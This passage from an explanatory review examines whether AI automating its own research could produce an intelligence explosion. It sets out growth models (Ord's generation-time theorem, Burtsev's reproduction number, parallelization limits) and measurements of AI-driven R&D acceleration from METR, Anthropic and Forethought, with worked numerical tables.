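| 1.9 | 1.95 | 20 | 1.96 |
| 10 | 6 | none | 6.8 |
| 20 | 11 | none | 19 |
| 29 | 15.5 | none | about 360 |
| 30 | 16 | none | none |

The returns to research are the same in every column. With machines building machines, there is a singularity if f(x) is any positive power of x. Even f(x) = log(x), Roth's slowest case, gives exponential growth in the long run. Roth's conclusion that only f(x) = x produces exponential growth therefore depends on the number of machines staying the same.

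The objection does not work against Chollet, who assumed that successive discoveries shrink so fast that total knowledge has a limit. More chips would only get his AI to that limit sooner. The machine-building example generously assumes that twice as many machines can always build twice as many more. Shortages of energy, land or raw materials could prevent that, just as scarce chips could prevent a software explosion.

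If machines can reproduce in this way, better research may not be the main cause of faster growth. Trammell and Korinek reviewed economists' models of full automation and found that automating production alone would dramatically raise the growth rate. Automating research would speed up this change but might not cause it on its own.

### When AI pays for its own chips

For the loop to work, AI only has to earn the money for chip factories, not build them itself. Better AI raises output, some of the extra output pays for more chips, and the chips run more AI. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the loop can operate within a single company that buys computing power with its revenue, and that this is plainly happening already.

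*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines this economic loop with the loop in research. Its model has several sectors, and progress in one can make research in the others more productive. Growth becomes super-exponential, which the paper calls explosive, if the technological and economic loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

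An example with invented numbers shows how the loops combine. Suppose that 1 per cent better software speeds up software progress by 0.6 per cent and the building of chips by 0.5 per cent. Suppose also that 1 per cent more chips speeds up the building of chips by 0.7 per cent and software progress by 0.3 per cent. Software falls short of self-sustaining acceleration by 0.4 when the stock of chips is fixed, and chips fall short by 0.3 when software is fixed. With two such stocks, acceleration requires the product of the effects between them to exceed the product of the shortfalls:

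0.3 × 0.5 > 0.4 × 0.3

The left side is 0.15 and the right side is 0.12, so the two loops accelerate together, although neither could do so alone. If the effect of chips on software were only 0.2 per cent, the left side would be 0.10 and growth would slow down. For any number of stocks, the effects can be arranged in a square table. Growth accelerates if the table's dominant eigenvalue, a single number that measures how strongly all the loops reinforce each other, is greater than 1.

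An r below 1 for AI software would therefore rule out an intelligence explosion driven by software alone, but not one that also depends on building chips.

Davidson and colleagues' condition depends on labour's share of income, the returns to research in each sector and the share of tasks that AI has automated. If AI automated the same share of tasks in every sector, 13 per cent would be enough for explosive growth, and 8 per cent would double the economy's long-run growth rate. Automating a task in hardware research has about ten times as much effect on reaching the threshold as automating one in the production of final goods, because the returns to hardware research have been so high. In their simple simulation, AI automates all software research and 5 per cent of the tasks in other sectors, and a singularity follows within six years.

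These thresholds are so low partly because the calculation sets σ between tasks equal to 1, which means people can never become a bottleneck. With σ below 1, extra AI labour on some tasks would add less and less while people still had to do the others, and growth would trail off. Davidson and colleagues consider such bottlenecks important but find that automating new tasks fast enough can offset them. Tadepalli's condition on capability also requires automation to be fast enough to do this.

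Passing the threshold does not make growth fast. Davidson and colleagues write that when the loops are only just strong enough, output "may take many decades" to diverge. In the growth equation, the time until the singularity is

1/((p − 1) × initial growth rate)

An economy that starts at 3 per cent a year would take about 333 years with p = 1.1, and 67 even with p = 1.5. AI efficiency that starts by growing 2.5-fold a year would take only about 11 years with p = 1.1. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect the larger economic loops to be slower than the loop in software. A better algorithm can run on existing chips as soon as it is written, but extra revenue has to be spent on building power stations, chip factories and data centres before it speeds up any research.

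## How long each round of improvement takes

A better algorithm may take months to speed up research if developers first have to train and test a new AI that uses it. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord uses "generation time" to mean the time between one improved AI and the next one it helps build.

The growth equation dA/dt = kA^p leaves out the time each round of improvement takes. In it, every gain in capability immediately raises the speed of progress, as if the AI were rebuilding itself continuously. Ord compares the real process to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume rises in steps. These steps are short enough that a smooth equation describes the volume well. In AI research, the steps can last months or years, which is long enough to change the result.

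### Rounds that keep getting shorter

The idea of a shrinking generation time goes back to Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). He assumed that human computer scientists halve the cost of computing every four years, and that AI does the same work in proportion to its numbers. Once there is as much AI labour as human labour, the halving time drops to two years, and it keeps falling as computing gets cheaper and the same money buys more AI. His equations reach infinity about 11 years after that point if spending on AI is 10 million dollars a year, and in less than five years if it is 100 million. Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations break down near that date, but he still thought a hundredfold gain in those 11 years was very likely.

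Ord gives a simplified version in which AI does all the work. The first doubling of computing speed takes two years. The AI researchers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that half a year, and so on. The times add up to four years:

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4

Now suppose no round can take less than a month, perhaps because someone has to make and test the new chips. The table shows computing speed as a multiple of its starting value.

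| Time | No minimum | Minimum of 1 month | Minimum of 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 years 9 months | 16 | 16 | 8 |
| 4 years | none | 64 | 16 |
| 5 years | none | about 262,000 | 64 |
| 6 years | none | about 1.1 billion | 256 |

If each round of improvement takes a minimum amount of time, the singularity disappears. With a one-month minimum, speed still doubles twelve times a year, a 4,096-fold gain, while a six-month minimum limits the yearly gain to fourfold.

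These figures also assume that every round achieves a doubling. If each monthly round brought a gain of only 10 per cent, the yearly gain would be about threefold, less than the tenfold yearly growth in effective compute that Genewein and colleagues estimate for AI today. A sceptic who relies on a minimum generation time therefore also needs a limit on the gain from each round.

### Super-exponential growth without a singularity

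Even in a smooth equation, growth can accelerate forever without reaching infinity by a fixed date. Ord replaces kA^p with an arbitrary positive function f:

dA/dt = f(A)

At level A, a small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up these times from the starting level A₀ to infinity gives the date of the singularity:

t* = ∫ dA/f(A)

If the integral is finite, there is a singularity at t*. Otherwise, capability never becomes infinite, however fast it grows. When f(A) = A^p and capability starts at 1, the integral is 1/(p − 1) for p above 1 and infinite otherwise, so super-exponential growth and a singularity always occur together in the growth equation.

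The function f(A) = A log A passes Jafari and colleagues' test, although its growth is super-exponential. The integral of 1/(A log A) is log(log A), which rises without limit, although extremely slowly, so there is no singularity. Instead, A grows as an exponential of an exponential.

The roboticist Hans Moravec had found this borderline two decades earlier. In his *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), computers produce knowledge at a rate equal to their speed. If speed is proportional to knowledge, growth is exponential, but if speed is proportional to the square of knowledge, there is a singularity. Moravec had expected growth between these two cases to be tame. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003), he tried functions that rise only slightly faster than A. The table shows how long growth takes to reach various levels from 1 under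 two of these functions, with exponential growth for comparison.

| Level of A | f(A) = A | f(A) = A(1 + ln A) | f(A) = A(1 + ln A)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 13.8 | 2.7 | 0.93 |
| 10^100 | 230 | 5.4 | 0.996 |
| 10^1,000,000 | 2.3 million | 14.6 | 0.9999996 |
| Infinity | never | never | 1 |

Squaring the logarithm brings the singularity back. Without the square, A still reaches a million digits in less than 15 units of time, so the absence of a singularity is not very reassuring.

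The example also shows that a measured growth exponent above 1 does not establish that a singularity will occur. For f(A) = A log A, the exponent measured at level A is 1 + 1/ln A, which is about 1.14 when A is 1,000 and 1.07 when A is a million. The exponent always exceeds 1, but there is never a singularity.

Ord suggests that such a function, f(A) = A log A, could arise if A is the number of AI researchers and each one's productivity rises with the logarithm of that number, because they learn a little from each other's work. But he concedes that growth could easily fall below this narrow range if researchers duplicate work or new ideas become harder to find. Growth of this kind becomes much more likely once the model includes the generation time.

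### Ord's theorem

Let Tₙ be the length of the nth round and ΔAₙ the finite gain in capability from it. Ord proves that capability has a finite-time singularity exactly when two conditions hold:

- the round lengths T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … have a finite sum
- the gains ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … add up to infinity

If the round lengths add up to infinity, only finitely many rounds can finish before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so capability is still finite on that date. If the gains have a finite sum, capability stays finite even after infinitely many rounds. But if the round lengths have a finite sum and the gains add up to infinity, infinitely many rounds finish before a fixed date, and capability passes every finite level by then.

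If rounds of improvement shorten too slowly, larger gains per round cannot make capability infinite in a finite time. In the growth equation with p = 2, capability that starts at 1 becomes infinite at t = 1. Suppose instead that the AI improves only at the end of each round, every round lasts 0.1 units of time, and the speed of progress during a round is the square of the AI's capability when the round began. Capability is then still finite at t = 1, after ten rounds, and at every later time.

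| Time | Smooth equation | Rounds of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.8 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 4.3 |
| 1.0 | none | 6.1 |
| 1.3 | none | 58 |
| 1.5 | none | about 16,000 |
| 1.7 | none | about 70 trillion |

Capability is finite at every date, but at t = 1.7 it is far beyond the point where almost any real process would have hit another limit. The fixed rounds delay the explosion by less than one unit of time.

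Two of Ord's examples show how different a singularity can be from what people usually fear. In the first, the nth round takes 1/n years and multiplies capability by 2^A, where A is the AI's current capability. The total time, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, is infinite, so there is no singularity. In the second, the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to capability. The total time is now finite but the gains still add up to infinity, so there is a singularity. If both AIs start with a capability of 1, the first reaches a 620-digit number after about two years. The second reaches about 3 in that time and about 500 after a century, then becomes infinite a few months later.

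If rounds have a minimum length, however short, their lengths must add up to infinity. A finite-time singularity is then impossible, whatever the returns to research. This is the strongest impossibility result of any of the models, because it needs no assumption about how hard ideas are to find. Growth after the rounds reach their minimum length depends on the gains:

- If each round adds the same amount, capability grows linearly.
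- If each round multiplies capability by the same factor, growth is exponential, possibly at an enormous rate.
- If the factor keeps rising, growth remains super-exponential.

Ord finds a constant factor quite plausible. In that case, growth would first be exponential at the speed of human research, then super-exponential while AI shortened the rounds, then exponential again at the speed of machines. It would finally level off at some ceiling on capability. The theorem does not determine how high capability would be by then. It is also consistent with a fixed speed-up of research and with a period of acceleration that compresses decades of progress into a year.

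People who track AI progress could easily miss the distinction because they usually measure doubling times, which combine the length of a round with the gain from it. If rounds always last six months but multiply capability by 2, then 4, then 16, the doubling time falls from six months to three, then one and a half. The doubling time can approach zero without producing a singularity if the length of each round stays the same.

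### How short a round could be

The theorem doesn't determine whether rounds have a minimum length. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that they could become arbitrarily short, but the length depends on what the AI is improving. Replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips takes decades, improving the methods for the main stage of training takes months, and an AI can rewrite the software tools around it in seconds. He expects the gains from the fastest kinds of improvement to run out soon if nothing else about the AI changes.

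The longest step in improving AI software seems to be training. Chan and colleagues report that training runs can take three months or more, and that there is no direct evidence of how much this limits progress. Developers can avoid some of the delay by improving a model they have already trained. Epoch AI found that the training time of leading language models had grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It also estimated that runs longer than about nine months are a poor investment, since a company that waits can use better chips and algorithms. But the growth in training times doesn't show how short training could be, because companies were choosing to train larger models. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) warns that a larger gain in one generation need not shorten the next, partly because testing may become more expensive.

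There is a physical reason for some minimum. Training consists of many steps, each of which needs the result of the one before. In *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (2024), each step passes data forwards and backwards through the layers of the network, which requires at least four matrix multiplications per layer, one after another. The minimum training time is therefore

4 × number of layers × time per multiplication × number of steps

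More chips cannot reduce the minimum training time. With invented figures of 100 layers, ten microseconds per multiplication and a million steps, the minimum is 4,000 seconds, or a little over an hour. A minimum of that size would rule out a singularity but would hardly slow down an explosion. Larger models generally need more steps, so their minimum could be much longer.

Training could also get shorter as AI improves. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers a company that uses some of its efficiency gains to train equally capable models in less time. The paper's central estimate is that, without retraining, software has to double five times before the pace of progress doubles. Halving the training time as well takes a sixth doubling. In the growth equation, this lowers p from 1.2 to about 1.17, and acceleration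 takes about 20 per cent longer. In an extreme case where the pace would otherwise double with every doubling of software, p falls from 2 to 1.5.

The delay depends on how long training takes when AI takes over the research. In Forethought's simulation, starting with 100-day training runs roughly triples the time software needs to reach infinity, from 5 months to about 16, while starting with 30-day runs roughly doubles it. These models still have a singularity only because retraining time can shrink towards zero. Forethought also assumes that adding chips can speed up training enough, and acknowledges that retraining could otherwise slow progress much more.

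### Delay and the reproduction number

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) uses a smooth equation instead of separate rounds, and lets the speed of progress depend on what AI could do some time ago. It defines capability as the logarithm of how much cheaper a fixed set of research tasks has become. In the model, improvements in AI raise research productivity after a delay τ, while further progress gets harder.

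Epidemiologists use a reproduction number for how many people each infected person infects. Burtsev defines a similar number for improvements in AI:

reproduction number = χa/frontier hardness

Here, a is how strongly better AI could raise later research productivity, and χ is the fraction of that gain that survives testing, training and deployment. Burtsev's σ, or frontier hardness, is how quickly progress gets harder. Suppose a small improvement could raise later productivity by 3 per cent, half of that gain survives, and the improvement makes further progress 1 per cent harder. The reproduction number is then 1.5. A small lead over the path that AI would otherwise have followed grows by itself if this number is above 1 and fades if it is below 1.

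The delay does not affect whether the reproduction number exceeds 1, but it limits how fast a lead can grow. The table applies Burtsev's equation with a reproduction number of 2. At the slowest pace of research shown, the hardening frontier alone would shrink a lead by 63 per cent in a year.

| Pace of research | Time for a lead to double with no delay | With a delay of 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.3 months | 15.6 months |
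| 10 | 25 days | 7.1 months |
| 100 | 2.5 days | 6.1 months |

More researchers or chips can raise the pace of progress, but if the reproduction number is 2 and an improvement takes six months to contribute to further improvement, a lead can at most double every six months. In general, a lead's growth rate cannot exceed ln(R)/τ, where R is the reproduction number and τ is this delay. The pace does not change R in the basic model, so the speed of progress is not evidence for or against self-amplification.

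A self-amplifying phase can end because ideas run out. Burtsev assumes that each research paradigm has an upper limit on capability, set at 1, and that frontier hardness is 2/(1 − x) at capability x. If χa stays at 6, the reproduction number starts at 3, falls to 1.5 halfway to the limit, drops below 1 two-thirds of the way there, and reaches 0.6 at four-fifths. Once it is below 1, progress continues but small leads no longer grow. A new paradigm could raise the limit and start another self-amplifying phase. As in Chollet's model, the phase ends because of an assumed limit, and nobody has measured how high that limit is.

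Burtsev then simulates how long AI takes to get from what he calls artificial general intelligence (AGI), at 0.5 on his scale, to artificial superintelligence (ASI), at 0.8. He uses a delay of half a year.

| Strength of feedback, a | Years until AGI | Further years until ASI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

Burtsev chose the values of a to produce different kinds of growth, so none of these dates is a forecast. With a = 0.5, the reproduction number never exceeds 1, yet feedback still makes ASI arrive 22 years earlier. A delay of six months does not guarantee six months between two milestones. With a = 15, AI gets from AGI to ASI in less time than the delay, so all the feedback during that step comes from earlier systems, below the AGI level, whose improvements are only then taking effect.

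### Research that cannot be done in parallel

Each round of improvement might still take a long time even with a vast AI workforce, because some work has to happen in sequence. Jones's equation leaves out this constraint. With λ = 0.6, it implies that about 74 million times as many researchers could make a year's progress in ten minutes.

In a report for Epoch AI, *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that this cannot be right. He imagines a factory where robots build robots. No number of today's engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. A good enough simulator might let them test many changes at once, but someone would have to develop it first.

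Trammell adds what he calls parallelization technology to the standard model, meaning anything that helps researchers divide up work and combine the results, such as software for coordinating teams of AI agents. Useful research effort depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the technology for using them all at once. The limit this technology places on research effort can rise as the technology improves, unlike a fixed minimum on the length of a round.

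In a simple model, the number of researchers who can usefully work at once rises as A^m, while the AI workforce rises in proportion to A. If m is below 1, the workforce eventually exceeds that number, and the growth exponent p becomes 1 + λm − β. The table uses λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4.

| m | p | Growth in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 1.2 | Singularity, as in the standard model |
| 0.8 | 1.08 | Singularity, but later |
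| 2/3 | 1 | Exponential |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | Slower than exponential |

The returns to research, λ/β, are 1.5 in every row, so an estimate of r above 1 cannot establish that automated research would accelerate. Trammell still thinks it probably would, and notes that an r below 1 would rule out an explosion with fixed inputs in his model too.

Trammell identifies two reasons why AI research is hard to do in parallel. Some computations in an experiment have to wait for earlier ones, and researchers have to learn from each other's results and avoid repeating each other's work. AIs may find coordination much easier than people do, since they can start with the same knowledge and share their records immediately. Trammell expects this to bring a large one-time gain, after which the limit on parallel work could matter again. Copies of the same AI also tend to share blind spots, though developers might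 be able to make them more varied.

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) argues that new insights come one after another, so only faster thinking, not more agents, can speed them up. Solomonoff expected a single large machine to do better than many separate researchers, because its parts could share ideas in full detail instead of through language.

According to Trammell, researchers have barely studied how much these limits matter. He proposes testing this by giving larger and larger teams of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and the same amount of time. The results would show the team size at which extra agents begin to duplicate work, and whether better coordination tools increase it.

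## What has been measured and how far it decides the question

All of these models can produce either an explosion or a slowdown, depending on a few quantities that researchers have only begun to estimate. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues put the available estimates into their model to see whether AI's contribution to AI research could sustain an acceleration without further growth in staff or chips. They found the contribution was probably still too weak, although one of the estimates they list would reverse that conclusion.

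### The threshold and the current figure

Their condition for a self-sustaining acceleration multiplies three elasticities:

returns to research × research gained from capability × capability gained from efficiency > 1

The first factor is r, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency triples every year. Staff and chips for experiments also roughly tripled each year, so r is about 1.

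For the third factor, they measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. One unit is a small step, the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8. Across past models, 1 per cent more computing power for training went with about 0.065 more units, so one more unit took roughly 15 per cent more computing power. If a gain in algorithmic efficiency helps as much as an equal percentage increase in computing power, one more unit also takes about 15 per cent more efficiency.

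The middle factor is how much one more unit raises research productivity. Cunningham and colleagues found almost no direct evidence about it, so they worked out how large it would have to be to keep progress from slowing. With r = 1, a 15 per cent gain in efficiency requires 15 per cent more research effort to maintain the pace. A model that is one unit better must therefore make research at least 15 per cent more productive, or the next unit will take longer than the last.

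For a rough current figure, they compared Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when studies had not established that AI sped up engineering at all. Opus 4.8 scores 16 units higher. In a survey that Anthropic published with a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, its staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 units is about 9 per cent per unit, whereas 15 per cent per unit would have produced a more than ninefold gain.

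Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. The figure also covers only people's work, which is one input to research. If people's work counts for a third of research effort and σ is 1, making that work four times as productive raises research effort 1.6-fold, or 3 per cent per unit.

But they also think the true figure is rising. Going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2, and an average over 16 units does not show this change. If all of the gain had come from the last eight units, the recent figure would be about 19 per cent, which is above the threshold.

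Older studies offer another way to estimate the middle factor. They imply that one more unit is worth 15 to 30 per cent more AI researchers. How much this helps depends on the share of the research budget that pays for running AI researchers. At 30 per cent, the loop would reach the threshold if that share were about half, but at 15 per cent even the whole budget would barely be enough. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on this share. OpenAI has reported only that the part of its research computing power used to run AI for internal coding grew 100-fold in six months.

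### How fast algorithms improve

The result also depends on how fast algorithms improve. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year. The table shows the product of the three factors under each estimate, assuming that research effort triples every year and each unit makes research 9 per cent more productive.

| What the estimate covers | Yearly gain in efficiency | r | Product of the three factors |
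|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, small models | 1.5-fold | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Pretraining, largest models | 2.5-fold | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Pretraining, 2024 estimate | 3-fold | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| All software, 2025 estimate | 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| All software, 2026 estimate | 10-fold | 2.1 | 1.2 |

On the highest estimate, the loop is already strong enough to sustain an acceleration. But that doesn't follow if research effort also grew faster than threefold, as OpenAI's figure suggests it recently has.

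The estimates differ partly because they cover different things. Some cover only pretraining, the main stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict large amounts of text. The estimates for all software also include later improvements, such as further training by trial and error.

Researchers also cannot observe algorithmic progress directly, so they usually attribute to algorithms whatever improvement the growth in computing power does not explain. Suppose that matching a new model's performance with the old algorithms would take 12 times the computing power used for the previous model. If developers used four times as much, the algorithms improved threefold, but the improvement would be sixfold if they used twice as much. Little is known about the computing power used for models released since 2024, so the most recent estimates are the least certain.

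The gap between small and large models arises because some algorithms help only when there is enough computing power to use them. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case where capability equals computing power multiplied by the smaller of computing power and efficiency. With computing power at 100, raising efficiency from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but further gains in efficiency have no effect unless computing power also increases.

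But researchers may have found algorithms of this kind because they expected to get more chips. An AI working with a fixed number of chips might look for algorithms that make better use of small training runs, as academic labs already do to some extent.

### What AI companies report

In June 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic published an account of the company's progress towards recursive self-improvement. Fortune (2026) reports that Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, and that engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. Favaro and Clark also found that the Claude model Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for the models of 2025. *RSI Is the New AGI* quotes OpenAI as seeing "early signs of recursive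 self-improvement" in its own systems.

Research depends on more than code, so eight times as much code does not mean eight times as much research. In a July note, METR (2026) modelled research as a combination of code and everything else researchers produce, where σ measures how easily one can replace the other. In the model, when AI makes coding faster, researchers move their time to wherever it is most useful. The table shows how much total research output rises in the model when code output rises eightfold.

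| σ between code and other work | Coding took half of researchers' time before AI | Coding took a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.7 times | 1.6 times |
| 1 | 2.8 times | 1.7 times |
| 2 | 2.9 times | 1.7 times |

Within this range, σ makes little difference, but the share of time that researchers used to spend on coding matters a lot. The figures also depend on the assumption that the extra code is as useful as the code people wrote before, which is doubtful if engineers now build things that were not previously worth the effort.

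Surveys have the same problem. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much more value they created with AI. It asked about value rather than time saved because people may use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped, such as building an interactive data dashboard. Respondents reported 1.4-fold to twofold gains, well below the fourfold gain in Anthropic's survey. In its review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026) concluded that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and how its questions were framed.

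Controlled trials would be better evidence, but they have become difficult to run. METR (2026) reported in February that more and more developers were declining to take part in its trial because they did not want to work without AI. Their absence probably made the measured speed-up too low. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who took part. It also could not reliably time developers who ran several AI agents at once.

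### METR's measurements

METR also measures what AI systems can do. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updates its time horizons, adding some tasks that take people far longer than the earlier ones and others that are more open-ended. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially. In METR's original measurements, the horizon doubled every four months. That is very fast, but exponential growth alone does not mean that the growth rate is rising.

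The models did worse when a task required judgement. According to Newsroom America, METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Cunningham and colleagues allow for such a gap by modelling the narrow abilities that improve algorithms separately from the broad abilities that are useful elsewhere. Only the narrow ones have to improve for the loop to work, so AI could get better at optimising algorithms at an accelerating rate while its other abilities improved slowly. But if algorithms eventually improve only through new ideas or good judgement, weakness in those areas would slow the loop too.

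The most direct evidence about the pace of research inside a company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent 11 weeks there, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the details of this estimate:

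| Measurement | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
| Anthropic's version of the capabilities index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, though it thought other causes had contributed in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation. METR also saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

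Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic had said in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of the same document. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either figure.

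### Why fast progress is not evidence of a self-sustaining loop

Even if Anthropic's pace has exactly doubled, the loop may still be too weak to sustain itself. Suppose the product of the three factors is 0.5. A 1 per cent gain in efficiency then leads to another 0.5 per cent, which leads to another 0.25 per cent, and so on. The total is

1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 2

If the number of researchers keeps growing at a steady rate, a loop of this strength eventually makes efficiency grow twice as fast as it would without AI's help, and a loop of strength 0.75 makes it grow four times as fast. The acceleration isn't self-sustaining in either case, because percentage growth would slow if Anthropic, which is still adding people and chips, stopped adding them.

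In Burtsev's model too, rapid progress is not evidence of self-amplification, which can go unnoticed for years. For example, a small lead would take about 21 years to double if the reproduction number were 1.05, improvements took six months to feed back into research, and the growing difficulty of progress would by itself shrink the lead by 63 per cent in a year. Burtsev argues that researchers should measure how strongly each generation of AI helps the next and how quickly the work gets harder, rather than rely on how fast benchmark scores rise.

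Measuring one company may not be enough either, since companies learn from each other. For example, suppose two companies each have a reproduction number of 0.7 from their own improvements and another 0.4 from the other's. Neither could sustain an acceleration alone, but together they have a reproduction number of 1.1.

### How large a software explosion might be

The measurements so far describe AI that assists people. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, considers what might happen after AI takes over all AI research. It assumes that 30 AI systems replace each researcher, each as capable as that person and thinking 30 times as fast, and that the stock of chips then stays fixed. Three parameters largely determine the result:

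| Parameter | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 to 32 times | 8 times |
| Returns to research, r | 0.4 to 3.6 | 1.2 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of progress at recent rates | 6 to 16 | 11 |

The estimate of the initial speed-up comes partly from a survey of five AI researchers. Their direct estimates imply that software progress would become about ten times as fast, while their estimates for separate sources of speed-up imply a 28-fold increase. A simple model of research gives a 15-fold increase. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median because earlier AI systems would already have made some of the easiest improvements.

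They start from the same estimate of r that Eth and Davidson used, 1.4 for image recognition, and adjust it for much the same reasons. Greater capability and improvements made after training raise it to 4. Holding the chips fixed lowers it to 1.7, and worsening returns by 2030 lower it to 1.2. These adjustments are much larger than the final estimate's distance from 1, so it remains uncertain whether growth would speed up or slow down.

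The distance to the limits is the most speculative parameter. Davidson and Houlden suppose that training the first such AI takes about 10,000 times as much computation as a human brain uses to learn over a lifetime. They then guess how far learning could improve beyond the brain, for example with better data or with algorithms that biology cannot use. In total, they allow for efficiency to improve by a factor of between one million and ten quadrillion (10^16).

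In the model, r falls steadily as software approaches its limits, so even an explosion eventually slows down. Their simulations gave these probabilities:

| Total AI progress, at recent rates | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years' worth | 18% | 12% |

These figures count progress from both software and hardware at past rates. The model assumes that software produced half of past progress, so three years of combined progress requires six years of software progress at the past rate.

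The 57 per cent is therefore not the probability that growth keeps accelerating. If software progress became eight times as fast and then stayed at that pace, AI would make four years' worth of total progress in one year. Even with r below 1, a simulation can pass the three-year mark if the initial speed-up is large and fades slowly.

The model assumes that σ between labour and computing power is 1, which is between Whitfill and Wu's two conflicting estimates. If σ were well below 1, progress would slow much sooner. Davidson and Houlden call their work a back-of-the-envelope calculation and say they don't put much faith in the specific numbers.

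### What a finite record can establish

Better data would narrow these ranges, but *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that measurements over a finite range cannot by themselves show whether there will be a finite-time singularity.

Two hypothetical AI systems start with a capability of 1. Researchers measure each system's growth exponent p until its capability reaches 1,000, with k = 1 in the growth equation.

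| | p from 1 to 1,000 | p above 1,000 | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|---|
| System 1 | 1.2 | 1 | Exponential growth, no singularity |
| System 2 | 0.8 | 2 | Singularity at t = 18.9 |

Extrapolating from even perfectly accurate measurements would give the wrong answer for both systems. System 1 accelerates throughout the measured range but never reaches a singularity, while System 2 reaches one even though its percentage growth rate falls throughout that range.

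If we assume that p is the same at every level, we need to measure it at only one. But this is an assumption about the form of the function, and data from the measured range cannot confirm that it holds beyond that range. Anyone who measures p = 0.8 and concludes that an explosion is impossible relies on this assumption, as does anyone who measures p = 1.2 and predicts a singularity.

Ord still counts an exponent above 1 as some evidence for an explosion and one below 1 as some evidence against. He suggests also checking whether the exponent is changing and how far the generation time could fall. To help with the latter, he thinks it may be a good idea to require leading AI companies to report their generation times.

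Measurement error makes the problem worse when p is close to 1. As capability grows a thousandfold, the percentage growth rate rises by 41 per cent if p is 1.05 and falls by 29 per cent if p is 0.95. METR's estimates of the change in Anthropic's pace range from a 10 per cent rise to almost a tripling, depending on the analysis choices. Researchers would also have to separate the effect of AI from growth in staff and chips. Of Tadepalli's simulations, 49 per cent produced an explosion, and many are close enough to the dividing line for such errors to matter.

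### The next few years

Near-term forecasts need much less information, because the time until AI reaches a given level depends only on how fast it improves up to that level. The table shows how long a thousandfold gain in algorithmic efficiency takes from two starting speeds.

| Growth exponent p | Starting at 3-fold a year | Starting twice as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9.1 years | 4.5 years |
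| 1 | 6.3 years | 3.1 years |
| 1.1 | 4.5 years | 2.3 years |

With an exponent of p = 0.9 and the faster start, a thousandfold gain in efficiency takes 4.5 years, the same as with p = 1.1 and the slower start. Only the second path leads to a singularity, but a government would have the same amount of time to prepare for the gain on either path. The present pace of progress, which researchers can measure, matters about as much here as the exponent.

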